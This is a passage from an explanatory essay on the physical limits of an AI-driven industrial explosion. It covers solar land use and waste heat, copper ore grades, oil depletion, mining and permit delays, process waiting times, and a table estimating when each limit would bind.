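Solar power largely avoids this problem. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, whereas a solar panel uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The exception is bright ground, which would have reflected more of the light. If desert sand reflects 35% of the sunlight and a panel reflects only 10%, the panel absorbs an extra quarter of the incoming light, about the same share that a good panel turns into electricity. Panels in such a desert would therefore add roughly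 as much heat as the electricity they supply.

Solar panels also need a lot of land. Binder assumes a sunny site where panels deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, after allowing for nights, dust and losses. Supplying the 20 terawatts the world uses today would take 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain. Supplying a hundred times as much power would take a third of the world's land.

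The panels in this design use iodine and caesium, and at around 100 terawatts they would require more of each than today's reserves contain. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium. Copper is harder to avoid, and a 1,000-terawatt system would contain 884 million tonnes of it, or 90% of known reserves. Binder writes that copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of the land, which is true only if miners can also use undiscovered deposits that geologists expect to exist.

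### Poorer ores and the end of oil

Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so miners process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, which means that doubling the world's machines and buildings would take about as much again. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, Binder estimates how far the ore would decline:

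| Size of the economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | About 1.4 times as much |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Its atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting copper from mineral grains.

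Poorer ore would still do little to slow an automated economy. Binder finds that mining is only about 1% of output, so tripling its costs would take up another 2% of output. In the full calculation, costlier metals add about a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months. Aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, could also replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current, but it weighs half as much.

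Oil would run short much sooner, because people burn most of it. They have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building an economy four times today's size with present methods would use up most of the rest. Natural gas would last until the economy had grown eight- to tenfold. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, which take more capital per unit of energy. At today's costs, Binder expects such an economy to double in closer to two years than one. Energy would then limit the growth of everything else. Solar power plants would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves, compared with less than a month for steel mills or machine-tool factories.

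### Whether mining can grow that fast

Mining may be harder to expand than its small share of output suggests. If the economy doubles in two years and this takes 800 million tonnes of copper, mines have to produce 400 million tonnes a year, about 17 times as much as now. They would have to dig up at least 80 billion tonnes of rock a year and store the waste. An input-output table includes the cost of the excavators, but not the time it takes to find ore, gain the support of the people who live there and build a safe dam for the waste.

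Permits can hold up a mine even when the ore is easy to find. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific seabed, contains more nickel and cobalt than all the reserves on land. As of 2025 nobody had mined it commercially, mainly because the International Seabed Authority had not finished writing the rules.

Shulman doubts that building restrictions would prevent very fast growth, because China and Dubai already build whole cities very quickly and the rewards for building would be much larger than they are today. His argument is plausible for factories, which can move to a country that wants them, but less convincing for mines, which have to be where the ore is.

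Rare metals could be harder to supply than copper. Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners may have to process 50 to 100 times the amount they want. A reader of Binder's post calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of these metals as prices rose, but gold is important in electronics.

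Erdil and Besiroglu still think it unlikely that scarce inputs such as land and energy would prevent explosive growth. They find that land and energy use could grow at least a hundredfold. An economy growing 30% a year would take about 18 years to expand that much, so on these figures, scarce land and energy would end explosive growth only after it had been under way for years.

### Waiting times that intelligence can't remove

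Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength. Refining copper to high purity takes about a week, because using a stronger current to speed it up makes the metal grow in spikes. A container ship needs roughly two weeks to cross the Pacific, and solar panels produce no power at night. Better planning can't speed up chemical processes such as curing and refining, but it can keep other work going during these waits.

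Durability tests can be even slower. Binder's solar design stores power in iron-air batteries, which need a catalyst that works for a year, but researchers have only shown it working for hundreds of hours. Engineers can speed up such a test with heat or heavy use, but they then have to know that the material ages in the same way as it would in normal use.

Binder points out in *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* that delays also sacrifice more growth as the economy speeds up. Suppose steel sits in a half-built factory for three months. Had it gone straight into use, it could have produced 19% growth in that time in an economy that doubles every year, or eightfold growth in one that doubles every month. Delays that hardly matter at first would therefore make monthly doublings very hard to sustain.

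Engineers could shorten many delays by designing for speed. Binder's panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would roll out over the ground and replace after a year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it, whereas today's silicon panels take about a year. After allowing for factories and delays, Binder finds that such a power system could double every ten days to a month. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains and could well be slower to double.

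### Fruit flies and rats

In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Based on these examples, Forethought treats a doubling time of days or weeks as a reasonable limit on how fast robot populations could ever grow. Rats are the more cautious comparison, since flies are weak and may be too simple to rebuild an industry.

A serious weakness of this comparison is that flies and rats eat food made by other organisms, much as von Neumann's machine drew on a sea of spare parts. They don't have to smelt metal or generate electricity. The fastest algae do live on sunlight and simple nutrients, and they double every couple of hours, but they can't build rigid structures or send power over long distances. Unlike a chip, a fly's brain also can't run whatever software is loaded onto it. On the other hand, evolution probably never found the fastest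 possible design. Animals prove that complicated things can copy themselves within weeks, but they are weak evidence about whether a chip factory could.

Forethought also considers it conceivable that effective compute will one day double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as it has recently. Even if training runs became short enough to allow this, daily doublings could not last, because they would use up all 12 orders of magnitude of possible software improvement within 40 days.

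### Which limits would come first

The first limits on growth are shortages of chips, memory and grid connections, which already apply this decade. A software explosion on existing chips could reach the ceiling on software improvement before energy or ore became a constraint. Present chip technology will reach its limit in about 16 years if computing per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, and sooner if AI speeds up the research.

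A self-copying industry would face permits and construction delays from the start, and resource limits later. The table assumes that energy and material use grow at the same rate as the economy. The economy's first two doublings take 4.3 and 2.3 years, as in Binder's model of the transition, and each later one takes two years.

| Limit | Size of the economy when it binds | Years after AI can do all work |
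|---|---|---|
| Oil | 4 times today's | About 7 |
| Copper from ordinary ore | 10 times | About 9 |
| Waste heat, if most energy is not solar | 100 times | About 16 |
| Land for solar panels | 300 times | About 19 |

Substitutes could push back the first two dates, and more efficient machines could push back all four. After that, energy use could keep growing only in space. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, which is enough for another 31 doublings, or about 60 years at the same pace.
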